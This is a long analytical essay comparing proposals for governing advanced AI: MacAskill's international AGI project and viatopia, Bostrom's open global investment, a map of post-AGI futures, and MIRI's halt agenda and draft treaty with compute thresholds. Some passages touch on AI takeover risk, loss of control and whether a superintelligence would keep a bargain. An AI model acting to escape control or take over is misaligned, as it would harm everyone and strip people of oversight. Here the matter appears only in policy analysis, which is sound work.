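Intelsat began under interim agreements, which its founding governments signed in 1964. These gave an American company, Comsat, more than half the ownership and made it the manager of the system. They also provided for talks on permanent terms about five years later, so the founders could start building a satellite network before agreeing on how to run it in the long term. The talks opened in Washington in 1969. Governments began signing the definitive agreements in 1971, and these came into force in 1973, giving other countries more power.

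Interim agreements suit an author in MacAskill's position, who wants a design ready but expects its details to be wrong. With an interim agreement, governments can adopt something concrete while warning everyone who relies on it that the terms will change. That warning should slow the fourth step of hardening, in which contracts and careers come to depend on a provisional choice.

But the Intelsat talks took place between countries that still needed one another. A global telephone link needs a ground station at each end, and owning the satellites didn't give the United States the means to overpower its partners. Five years after AGI, the balance of power could be very different. If AI were producing a century of technological progress in a decade, those five years would contain about 50 years of it. Half the project's computers would be on American soil. A country that had pulled far ahead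 would have little reason to accept a smaller share. MacAskill's off switches and divided model are meant to prevent this, so the interim clause depends on those safeguards working.

The draft also does not specify what happens if the talks break down. If the interim terms continue, the country they favour can stall, and if they lapse, members could leave with what they have learned and resume the race. A better clause might keep the safety rules in force but let the American majority expire, giving the strongest member a reason to finish the talks. The date could also come before AGI, while every founder still has something to bargain with.

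### What the detail was worth

Both designs exposed problems that a list of criteria would have hidden. Wei Dai, for example, asked what Anthropic's first investors deserve because OGI would leave particular people with particular shares. The earlier criterion of universal benefit, proposed by Bostrom and his co-authors, gives nobody a reason to ask that. Another LessWrong reader asked whether the model could work in China, where property rights are weaker. Bostrom answered that a Chinese version would count as OGI only if foreign investors could rely on their rights, so weak property rights affect how likely that version is, not how good it would be. This is logically sound, but he had offered practicality as one of the model's main advantages, and a model that few countries could host is less practical.

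A similar difficulty came up over regulation. Bostrom replied to criticism by explaining that OGI is compatible with strict rules on profits, government prizes for useful AI and a good deal of public investment. The critic agreed, but pointed out that the paper recommends OGI partly because it needs no massive public funding and suits the companies. A version with heavy spending and rules the companies hate would lose those advantages. An author who defends a flexible model can answer each objection by adding a feature while still claiming the benefits of the simple version. Fixing a full set of terms before making comparisons would prevent this. MacAskill's percentages are closer to a fixed set of terms than Bostrom's optional features are.

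The comparison also favours OGI because Bostrom develops it in more detail. He gives AGI Corp a share structure, a charter and several defences against seizure, but gives the CERN and Manhattan models no budget, voting rule or safeguards. When he discusses who could take part, he describes OGI in its ideal form, but he doubts that any "currently feasible version" of a CERN for AGI would be large enough to take a commanding lead. An advocate of a CERN could reverse this by designing a generous laboratory and comparing it with today's AI companies. MacAskill's note has the opposite bias, giving only a few lines in a table to regulated private enterprise, which is roughly the subject of Bostrom's whole paper.

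The comparison also leaves out some options. When a reader argued that nobody should build AGI, Bostrom replied that the paper doesn't address whether developing it is desirable. He is entitled to limit his subject, but the table therefore omits proposals to halt development, and a policymaker who relied on it would be choosing only among ways to develop AGI.

The two texts give a fairer comparison together than either does alone, because each fully describes the model that the other only sketches. If some governments thought a new model was too dangerous to release, basic US-OGI would let the company or the American government stop it, and everyone else would have to persuade one of them. Under MacAskill's summary, any four of the nine founders could block the release by withholding their agreement. Bostrom could add a similar veto through his shared off switch, but that would make AGI Corp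 less attractive to the United States. A government that cares mainly about stopping a dangerous release would have a clear reason to prefer MacAskill's design, unless it expects AGI to arrive before the treaty is concluded.

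## Viatopia and the mapping of visions for society after AGI

Bostrom and MacAskill each designed one organisation for building AGI. Other writers have asked what whole societies should look like after AGI, which revives an old argument about whether anyone should design a society at all.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case against designing an ideal society. He described utopian planners as reasoning that sensible action needs an aim, so politics must start with a picture of the ideal society. Popper objected that no scientific method can settle a dispute about ultimate ideals, so planners who disagree end up using force. He also argued that rebuilding a society hurts many people, and that a government that has to ignore their complaints loses its main source of information about whether the plan is working. The work takes longer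 than a lifetime, and if the founders' successors have a different ideal, the sacrifices were for nothing. When a government changes everything at once, it also can't tell which change caused which result.

Popper recommended "piecemeal" reform, which means finding the most urgent evils, changing one institution at a time and correcting the mistakes. He accepted blueprints for single institutions, such as health insurance or courts of arbitration, because he thought they were fairly simple and that an error in one would do limited damage. AGI Corp and MacAskill's nine-country project are single institutions, so they are piecemeal in form. But an error in an institution that controls superintelligence might do enormous damage and might be impossible to correct.

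### Ideals for AI governance

Dafoe, who co-wrote the "vector field" paper, identified "AI ideal governance" as a field in his 2018 research agenda. Its subject is what the institutions and norms governing AI should eventually look like. Research on AI companies usually begins with their present incentives and the rules they have to follow, whereas a researcher in ideal governance might ask what a company committed to safety would write in its constitution. In 2022 Rory Gillis defended this approach against the charges that ideals are dangerous, demotivating and useless for action.

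One form of the first charge is that an ideal imposes a single way of life on everyone. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, listed dozens of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and the reader's parents, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for them all. Gillis answers that an ideal can cover institutions and leave personal lives alone, or can make freedom its main feature. When the writer Holden Karnofsky polled people about several imagined utopias, the one built around freedom did much better than the less liberal ones. Gillis's reply succeeds because it shows that an ideal society need not be uniform.

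The other form of the charge is that a sufficiently attractive goal makes people excuse suffering in the present. Gillis replies that nobody has to treat an ideal as fixed, since people can update it when they think of something better. An essayist can do this much more easily than a government can. Popper worried about what happens after officials have spent the money and silenced the complaints, which is the fourth step of hardening on the scale of a country. Because Gillis sets the historical record aside and asks only whether ideals are dangerous by nature, his reply defends writing about them but does not answer Popper's argument about carrying them out.

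On motivation, Gillis cites Silicon Valley founders inspired by visions of a grander future and Al Gore's speech about a planetary information network. He concedes that weird ideals may not persuade anyone. A commenter replied that nearly every detailed ideal for life after advanced AI will seem weird, just as a modern democracy would have baffled an educated person in medieval Europe. Gillis's examples show that visions can motivate some people, but they also make the first charge harder to dismiss, because a vision that inspires someone to found a company could also inspire them to skip the safeguards.

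His strongest reply is to the charge of uselessness. People who want machines to do only the dull work have reason to favour AI that assists human workers, while people who want machines to do all the work have reason to favour a universal basic income. The choice between these ideals affects policy now, even if neither is ever fully achieved. But the useful information comes from comparing the two ideals, so the example supports option maps at least as much as blueprints.

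### A waystation

MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, agrees with Popper in rejecting utopias, most of which have looked terrible to later generations. But he also thinks piecemeal reform is inadequate, because the transition to superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and people would need some way to rank them. For example, they would have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down while they got better at coordinating.

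His third position is to aim for viatopia. MacAskill argues that people can identify what would put a society in a good position to reach an excellent future without knowing what that future is. Similarly, a teenager with no idea what career to choose can still benefit from a good education, and lost hikers can climb to higher ground before they know which way to walk.

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the best society would be. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take. Another is Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which people can freely leave any community and no community can impose its vision on the others. MacAskill no longer wants to assume that the reflection would be long, because superintelligence could do an immense amount of thinking in a few years.

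He models part of his list of conditions on John Rawls's "primary goods", things rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. The equivalents for a society might be material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society steer. The society should keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, organise debate so that better arguments win over time, make decisions in ways that help people achieve what they value, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the list "provisional" and says it illustrates viatopia rather than defining it.

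A footnote defines viatopia in terms of V*, the value of the outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a very well-informed observer would judge it today. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half of V*. If V* is 100 and extinction is 0, a society with an even chance of either would qualify. So would a society that was certain to end up at 50 and had no way to change course.

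Neither society sounds "on track for a near-best future", and the second has no options left. On this definition, keeping options open is only a hypothesis about how to reach a high expected value. MacAskill offers another version for people who doubt that anyone can put numbers on value. It requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. This version would exclude both societies, and it fits his argument better.

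In the comments on MacAskill's essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The analogy with education partly answers this, since some things are useful for almost any plan. But planned waystations also have a poor record. Lenin presented the dictatorship of the proletariat as a transitional stage after which the state would wither away, but the Soviet state did not wither away.

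Another commenter, Simon, pointed out that piecemeal reformers also want wealth and safety, and asked when the two approaches would recommend different actions. Settling other star systems, which MacAskill wants to delay, may be the clearest case. A probe leaving the Solar System harms nobody today, so reformers who focus on the most urgent evils would never prioritize it.

### What became of the list

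Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the same essay under a shorter title, was supposed to be the first in a series, and MacAskill promised to discuss in later essays what viatopia might look like concretely. At the end of November 2026, Forethought's page of his articles, *William MacAskill*, listed thirteen later items, none with "viatopia" in the title. Several cover related subjects, including the character of AI systems and a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. The most concrete is the design for an international AGI project, which came out 19 days after the essay. MacAskill was still tentative about that design when 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, interviewed him in February.

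The criteria have so far led to more questions rather than a design. Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, summarises the viatopia part of that interview as a set of questions about who should hold power, how widely, when society should make its major decisions and by what process. The question of who should hold power fills a gap in the essay, which Mathers had noticed did not mention the concentration of power or wealth. In the interview, MacAskill described himself as "very pro distribution of power", because any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views and soon stops hearing from people who disagree. He had warned about AI-enabled autocracy before, so he had considered the problem even though his list left it out. He had called the list provisional, which made the omission easy to correct.

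Some readers proposed their own designs. Simon suggested that markets might be the best route to viatopia if governments prevented monopolies and taxed activities that harm third parties, arguing that markets without such failures maximise social welfare. Ord pointed out that the theorem Simon had in mind shows only that such markets reach an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing, which could be a splendid life for one person and misery for eight billion. Under a second theorem, markets can reach the best outcome if a government first redistributes wealth, perhaps radically. Simon agreed that redistribution was important. MacAskill's list would not have prevented the mistake, because a society could have abundance, technology and trade while one person owned nearly everything.

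In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025) mapped the stakeholders whose support a viatopia would need, two months before MacAskill's essay appeared.

One online commenter went furthest and turned the concept into six principles for any organisation building superintelligence to sign. Signatories would preserve optionality, distribute power, keep systems correctable, protect people's ability to deliberate, minimise catastrophic risk and share abundance. So far this is the ordinary development of an idea, though it resembles hardening because it turns an illustrative list into a set of commitments. The commenter called the principles a sketch and clearly changed MacAskill's list, adding the distribution of power and requiring signatories to share abundance as well as create it. Nobody appears to have adopted the principles or to treat them as the starting point that others must argue against.

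The change from criteria to principles still has consequences. Readers can weigh conflicting criteria against each other, but a company that signs a set of principles has to obey all of them at once. If it publishes a powerful model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run the model, it distributes power but cannot take the model back, so it may break the principle about correctability. The commenter would need to say which principle has priority for a company to know what it was agreeing to.

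### Keeping options open is also a programme

MacAskill wants viatopia to appeal to people with many different moral views. Rawls made a similar claim for his primary goods, and Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that these goods are not equally useful for every way of life. Money and free choice of occupation help someone with an individual plan much more than they help someone whose idea of a good life requires a whole community to share it. MacAskill's societal version has the same difficulty. A religious community that regards great wealth as a temptation has no reason to want material abundance, and one that takes its values from revelation may not want the better argument to win.

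In his comments on the essay, Wei Dai questioned whether people could recognise the better argument. He wrote that people disagree strongly about which ideas are better, that most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI may make this worse. He thought a solution would require a breakthrough in understanding how philosophical reasoning should work that was convincing enough for everyone to accept. This requirement is probably too demanding, because courts and scientific journals filter out some bad arguments without a complete theory of reasoning. But someone would have to choose the filter, and that choice would probably affect which views prevailed, for example if analytic philosophers judged the debate rather than bishops.

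The condition about stability is the hardest to keep neutral. A society cannot preserve options unless its institutions can stop people from closing them, and institutions that strong may be very hard to replace. MacAskill acknowledges this tension in the interview. He uses the term "lock-out" for locking in a process that is deliberately open-ended. His examples are a ban on settling other star systems before 2100 and the US Constitution, at least in its ideal form.

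The Constitution also shows how an open process can protect a particular outcome. Its article on amendments forbids depriving a state of its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Wyoming has as many senators as California, which has more than sixty times its population. The same article barred any amendment before 1808 to the clause protecting the import of slaves. The framers needed these terms to get agreement on the process, and the founders of a viatopia might have to make similar bargains.

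A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested a viatopia "all the way down", a society that never gives a final answer about how to live. Such a society would avoid a mistaken final choice, but it would also permanently rule out every way of life that depends on a binding commitment. The proposal is therefore a substantive ideal and would need to be defended as one.

Delay also carries risks. Let p be the chance that people would make a major irreversible decision well today, and q the chance that they would make it well after T years of reflection. Let h be the yearly risk of a catastrophe or coup that prevents them from making it. If nothing else matters, waiting is better only when q(1 − h)^T > p. Suppose reflection would raise the chance of a good decision from 40 to 60 per cent. Then it is worth waiting up to about 40 years if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, or about 400 years if it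 is 0.1 per cent.

The long reflection therefore depends on making the world very safe first. But that might require irreversible decisions about world government or control over AI, which are among the decisions the reflection is supposed to consider. People alive today also have an interest in faster AI development. About 60 million die each year, and some of them might have lived if AI had cured their diseases sooner. Viatopia does not require delaying medical progress, but a government that slows AI development to gain time for reflection may delay it anyway.

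Keeping options open can still be a good policy. A reversible error is usually better than an irreversible one, and people with very different values can accept that. But they will disagree about which options to protect, who should protect them and how much delay to accept. Supporters of viatopia need to argue for their answers, as supporters of any other political programme do.

### Five kinds of good future

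*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a full option map that covers viatopia alongside rival proposals. It sorts the proposals into five clusters, describes the assumptions and unsolved problems of each, and compares every cluster with the others.

| Cluster | Proposal | What has to be true | An unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | AI makes people so rich, and bargaining so cheap, that cooperation pays better than conflict | Defence is cheaper than attack | A last scramble for power before the abundance arrives |
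| Liberal pluralism | Communities live by their own values, and anyone may leave | People can leave even if others have far more capable AI | Nobody can leave the body that enforces the right to leave |
| Waypoint futures | Society puts off permanent choices, as in viatopia or the long reflection | What people learn is worth the delay | Who decides when the reflection is over |
| Cosmic bargains | Humanity accepts a limited share of the universe from its AI successors | People have something to bargain with | Knowing whether the AI will keep its word |
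| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer | The process does not distort what people want | Nobody can easily check the result |

The list of assumptions is the most useful part, because readers can test it. One assumption in the abundance cluster is that each addition to an actor's wealth matters less to it than the one before, which is not quite enough for abundance to bring peace. Suppose two states each own half of the world economy, and an attack by one would have an 80 per cent chance of winning it everything and a 20 per cent chance of losing it everything. If the value of wealth rises with its square root, keeping half gives that state about 71 per cent of the value of owning it all, while attacking gives an expected 80 per cent, so it attacks. If the economy grows a thousandfold, both values rise by the same factor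 and attacking is still better. Abundance brings peace in this example only if value levels off, so that half of a vast economy is almost as good as the whole.

The map describes a dilemma for cosmic bargains. People who cannot read an AI system's mind have no good reason to trust the deal it offers. But if they could read its mind well enough to trust the deal, they could probably have built a system that shared their values and would not need a deal. The ways out of the dilemma on the map, such as a superintelligence keeping its promises to build a reputation with other powerful agents, all depend on guesses about how the superintelligence would reason.

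In the centralised form of preference extrapolation, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", one powerful system would look for wishes that people would share after reflection, act only where agreement was strong, and stop visibly if it found none. In the decentralised form, each person has an AI representative, and the representatives bargain. This form gives less power to whoever writes the first program, but it cannot catch a moral error that everyone shares.

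The map also separates visions that specify a destination from those that specify a process for generating good outcomes. A cosmic bargain is a destination, because it fixes who gets what. Liberal pluralism, waypoint futures and abundance-driven cooperation are processes. The map explains well why a process is safer if nobody yet knows what to aim for. In practice the categories overlap, because a process that must last has to fix some things permanently. The map's discussion of lock-in acknowledges this problem and suggests rules that are hard but not impossible to change, like those of a constitution. It also acknowledges that a rule that is hard enough to change amounts to lock-in.

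Its most important finding is that most of these visions describe a stable arrangement but include little about the transition to it, when AI is advancing quickly and nobody has yet secured power. In the abundance cluster, states cooperate once everyone is rich, but until then each has a reason to grab what it can. Viatopia has the same gap, even though it is itself an intermediate stage. MacAskill's essay describes that stage but doesn't explain how to reach it from the present, which Arel was trying to do.

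*Summary of our workshop on post AGI outcomes* reports a similar gap. Its author had not yet heard an especially plausible path to a world that respects human interests after AGI, and thought the best plan was still to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Hoping that property rights hold is close to open global investment, though open global investment at least explains why they might.

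### How the clusters steer the reader

A map with no recommendation still influences what people choose, as climate scenarios have done, because readers tend to pick from the options in front of them. The post warns that its clusters overlap, differ in how abstract they are and work best as elements that people can combine. For example, liberal pluralism could set the rules during a waypoint phase, followed by a cosmic bargain. But the post gives the clusters five separate headings with the same subsections, so a reader in a hurry will probably treat them as alternatives to choose between.

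Some omissions matter more than the format. The author explains in a footnote that "successionist" visions, in which humanity hands the future to its AI successors, are left out because people dispute whether they are positive at all. But cosmic bargains, in which AI takes most of the universe and people keep a part, have a full cluster. Leaving out successionism makes these bargains look like the most anyone would concede, although some writers would concede everything. A future in which people use AI only as a tool and make every important decision themselves has only a short entry under "other" visions, so someone who wanted that future would have to notice that it was missing from the main list.

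The post acknowledges that its sources come almost entirely from AI safety, effective altruism and related schools of philosophy, with very little from religious or non-Western thought. It also says that most of the visions treat AI systems as tools or threats, and rarely as beings that might matter morally. A cluster built around digital minds could have changed the others. For instance, under liberal pluralism, a community could create minds that never want to leave, so the right to leave would not protect them, a problem the map mentions only in a footnote.

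The author favours liberal pluralism and argues for it in an appendix, labelled "strong opinions, weakly held". This works well, because readers can use the comparison without accepting the preference and can check whether the preference has influenced it. The comparison shows little obvious favouritism. The map lists five problems for liberal pluralism and only two for waypoint futures, partly because other writers had already criticised the long reflection in detail. The distinction between destinations and processes does slightly favour the author's side, because under it the ability to correct course counts as a success, while the benefit of a settled agreement that people can rely on gets less attention.

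A different layout might have led readers to different conclusions. According to the post, much of the disagreement about visions comes from differing beliefs about a few other questions, including whether attack or defence will have the advantage and whether a capable enough reasoner could discover moral truth. Someone who expects attackers to win may reluctantly prefer a single dominant power, while someone who expects defenders to win can accept spreading power widely. If the map began with these questions, readers would consider the evidence before saying which future they liked. The author suggests such a tree diagram as later work.

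The choice of clusters also affects the map's main practical advice, which is to speed up tools that help people reason, forecast and negotiate, because nearly all the visions need them. This is sensible advice for someone choosing among the five, but it may be wrong for an option the map leaves out. For example, people who want to stop the development of more capable AI would welcome better ways to verify a treaty but would have good reason to oppose faster work on AI agents that negotiate for their owners.

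## Recommending one course: MIRI's agenda for a halt

In May 2025, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, began with technical research on AI alignment and has concentrated more on policy since 2023. The paper catalogues about 400 research questions under four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. It also recommends one of the four, and its main request is that humanity "preserve the option to halt". The agenda therefore combines an open-problem list, an option map and a recommendation. The recommendation appears in the summary at the front, whereas the map of visions for society after AGI gave its author's preference in an appendix.

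### Four scenarios

Barnett and Scher expect AI companies to build superintelligence soon without knowing how to control it, and they think the likely result is human extinction. In the scenario they favour, governments first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments could build it without agreeing on when to use it. A halt would have up to three stages: emergency measures against an immediate danger, a pause of months or years, and a moratorium that could last decades.

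In the second scenario, the US government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. In the third, companies keep developing AI with little government interference. In the fourth, rival countries hold back one another's AI by threatening to sabotage it, much as nuclear powers deter each other. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four risks.

| Scenario | A sample question | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
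|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Could a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow do so? | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | How would the project notice that its strategy was too dangerous? | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | What could reduce racing between companies if the government mostly stays out? | High | High | Medium | Medium |
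| Threat of sabotage | How would countries sabotage each other's projects, and would that lead to escalation? | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the authors' own judgements. The halt rates no better on lock-in than light-touch regulation or the threat of sabotage. The authors also list as a drawback that a halt is "not a complete strategy".

### How the preference shaped the questions

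Answers to many of the questions would be useful even to people who reject a halt. Anyone planning AI policy would like to know where the world's AI chips are, how much computing power a dangerous model needs and how far American companies are ahead of Chinese ones. Barnett and Scher mark which scenarios their most important questions bear on, and most of these questions bear on several.

Their preference is clearest in the questions about changing course. The chapter on the national project ends with a section on pivoting from it to a halt, and the part on light-touch regulation ends in a similar way. The chapter on the halt has no section on how governments would discover that halting had been a mistake. Its questions do include how to balance false alarms against missed dangers before anyone uses the switch, and how to prevent authoritarian abuse. But they also include how to protect a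 halt from short-term political changes, and how to avoid getting locked into a situation where a long moratorium is harder to impose, such as one with substantial public disapproval. Someone equally worried about all kinds of lock-in would also ask what voters could do if they had good reasons to disapprove.

MIRI's agenda lists seven ways the national project could fail, from losing the lead to China to a power grab at home, but has no such list for the halt. A supporter of open global investment would have wanted the agenda to include questions about whether foreign shareholders could enforce their rights, but those questions matter little to anyone planning to stop the companies' main work.

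Barnett and Scher make their preference easy to examine. They openly call the other three strategies "reckless and dangerous", and an appendix lists the assumptions that readers are most likely to reject. One is that governments could agree on a long halt and enforce it. Another is that a Chinese victory in the race would be about as bad as an American one, because the winner's superintelligence would probably be misaligned. If alignment is easy, much of the argument for a halt fails. MIRI also published the summary as a blog post, which includes the table of ratings but not the appendix of assumptions behind them.

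### A treaty in fifteen articles

In November 2025 the same team published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI but let people keep using existing models.

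The main limits apply to the number of computing operations used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. These limits are strict enough to have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. MacAskill's international project would let outsiders use up to 10²⁷ without permission, a thousand times the 10²⁴ ceiling. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 for 16 in 2025) would have to keep the equipment in a monitored facility.

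Limits on computing would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit of 10²⁴ operations would match one ten times as large after about two years, and one a thousand times as large after a little over six. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make monitoring harder. The team says it is not excited about restricting research but sees no other way to make the halt last.

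According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an executive council, at first just the United States and China, would make decisions unanimously. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. They would hold a review conference every three years. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to cooperate during that year while the others made sure it could not pursue superintelligence afterwards.

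Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several possible conditions for lifting it, such as years of success in alignment research and broad agreement that its methods work, but leave the details open.

Under these rules, a halt would be much easier to keep than to end. Either government could block an amendment that eased the ban, and a country that left because it thought the ban was a mistake would lose the means to act on that view. The rules are reasonable if superintelligence would kill everyone, but if the danger turns out to be much smaller, they would make it hard to change course, which is the fourth step of hardening.

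### A firm aim with tentative clauses

MIRI announced the draft as an "example international agreement" and asked readers to help improve it. The draft also appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI's introduction there, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, explains that members of both houses of the US Congress had asked for concrete proposals. It calls the draft "a starting point, not an ending point" and admits that its authors are not policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes.

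These hedges apply to the agreement's clauses, not its aim. Scher and colleagues write that preventing superintelligence until people have dealt with the risks is "the only acceptable solution", and they hope the agreement can serve as "an end goal for AI governance". The halt is therefore a blueprint, while the thresholds and voting rules are a developed option. Scher and colleagues make it clearer what they are sure of than Bostrom does in his paper on open global investment, where the hedges covered the model's quality but not his conviction.

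The team also lists the drawbacks of its proposal. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could leak secrets, the world would lose some benefits of better AI, and governments could abuse the monitoring. An appendix describes a gradual route to the treaty, starting with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. An official who rejects the full halt could therefore still support the first steps.

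The abstract includes the important hedge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) kept that sentence when the paper appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July.

By September 2026, bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom sought a ban, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The campaigner Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. World leaders at the United Nations called for the race to superintelligence to slow down. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed their calls but wanted "practical solutions". A draft treaty such as MIRI's could help meet that demand. But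 many groups campaign for a ban, and none of these events shows that politicians used MIRI's text. No government appears to have adopted or formally proposed it.

Critics have mostly attacked the idea of a halt rather than particular clauses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of MIRI's models, recognised five nuclear-armed states, and the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that four more countries have since acquired nuclear weapons. That is arguably a good record for a nuclear weapons treaty over more than half a century, but by MIRI's own reasoning even one successful evasion of a halt would be too many, because MIRI believes that superintelligence built anywhere would probably be catastrophic.

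The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* uses a more recent case, from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic temporarily withdraw its strongest models. Anthropic could obey only by switching them off for all users, and it pointed out that people could already reproduce the vulnerability at issue in rival systems. The article concludes that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop it. The case shows that a halt can be blunt, but it involved one government acting against one company. MIRI wants an international agreement because rivals would carry on after a halt of that kind.

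### The case for recommending

The members of Congress who approached MIRI wanted to know what to do, and they could not have learned that from a list of 400 questions. Having an answer ready also helps because leaders who act in a sudden crisis will probably choose from existing texts. A precise text is easier to criticise. The missing voting condition in MacAskill's draft treaty, for example, was easier to spot because the draft was precise.

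*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the fullest case for advocacy. Its author runs CeSIA, a think tank that briefs policymakers, and discloses this interest. The author argues that useful ideas are plentiful but companies don't apply them. In one set of safety ratings, the best AI company scored 35 per cent, while a company that combined the best existing practices from every company would have scored 59 per cent.

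If undecided experts stay silent, officials will still hear from people with a commercial interest. The post cites a count of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. It also describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI. The organisations named no specific risk because they didn't want to put officials off. They left out the belief that mattered most to them, which is different from hedging to protect readers from false certainty. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own submission.

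Giving specific numbers can also lead to useful corrections. The post quotes a tentative estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45 to 7 per cent. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction, and the author added a note about this to the post.

The author considers two arguments that advocacy can backfire. Richard Ngo has argued that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can push people into harmful responses, such as founding new AI companies. This supports having a recommendation ready. Dean Ball objects that acting early could lock in a bad framework. The author replies that the disagreement depends mainly on the chance of catastrophe, and that if the chance of an AI takeover is about one in two, inaction is far more dangerous than a flawed rule. Another copy of the post, *The bottleneck is political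 will, not research*, omits "current" from the title, and its abstract begins, "We already know enough to act."

Short timelines can also be an argument against research itself. Even if AI systems do what their developers want, people will still face problems such as the welfare of digital minds, permanent mass unemployment and the possibility of serious moral error. Philosophers have made little progress on some comparable questions in 300 years, so another decade may not be enough. If there are five such problems and research has an independent, even chance of solving each, the chance of solving all five is about 3 per cent. Someone who accepts this reasoning might prefer to campaign for a pause, since leaving the problems to later AI works only if its help arrives in time. But a pause may be unachievable, and people might not use the extra time on problems they don't care about.

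### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers can help show when a recommendation is worth the risk. Suppose a good design is worth +10, a bad one that becomes entrenched is worth −10, and the existing default is worth −2. Governments have a 30% chance of adopting a recommended design, which has a 60% chance of being good. An option map has only a 10% chance of leading to a considered choice, but that choice has an 80% chance of being good. If the recommendation isn't adopted, or the map doesn't lead to a choice, the default continues.

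An adopted recommendation is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, or 4 more than the default, so the expected gain from publishing it is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. A considered choice made with the map is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, or 8 more than the default, so the expected gain from the map is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Recommending has the higher expected gain because it is three times as likely to change the outcome.

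If a hardened mistake is worth −20 instead, an adopted recommendation is worth −2, the same as the default, and publishing it gains nothing. The map still gains 0.6, so mapping wins. The two methods are equally good when a hardened mistake is worth −14. The value of the default matters just as much:

| Hardened mistake | Existing default | Gain from recommending | Gain from mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
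| −10 | −2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| −20 | −2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| −20 | −5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| −20 | −50 | 14.4 | 5.4 |

MIRI's view is close to the one in the last row. If extinction is the default outcome, even a badly designed halt is an improvement, and the best research output is the one governments are most likely to adopt.

The result is also sensitive to how often authors are right. With the values in the first row, mapping does better than recommending if the chance that the recommendation is good falls from 60 per cent to below about 53. Few people could estimate their own reliability that precisely, and those who are confident enough to recommend something may be the most likely to overestimate it.

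The model assumes that a design's chance of adoption is unrelated to its quality, but governments may be quickest to adopt designs that favour the powerful. It also assumes that every bad design becomes hard to change, although a review clause might catch some of them. It leaves out the option of publishing a map first and a recommendation later, or both together, as Barnett and Scher did. It also leaves out the effects of rival recommendations, which might cancel each other out or together amount to a map.

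The model gives a failed recommendation a value of zero, but failure could do harm in practice. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in 2026 to stop the construction of data centres. The policy writer Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that campaigns of this kind will probably fail and leave AI politics much worse off. If Leicht is right, the 70 per cent of cases in which governments reject the recommendation should have a negative value. In the first row, a loss of just over 0.57 in each of those cases would make mapping the better option. The model also uses a single scale of value, although people disagree about which designs are good.

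### Preventing a disaster and designing what follows

That disagreement is the main reason confidence about a halt does not carry over to the rest of post-AGI governance. People with very different moral views can agree that human extinction would be terrible, but they don't agree on who should own distant stars or whether a digital mind should have a vote. Inspectors can also count chips, but no inspection could establish that a constitution for people and digital minds is just.

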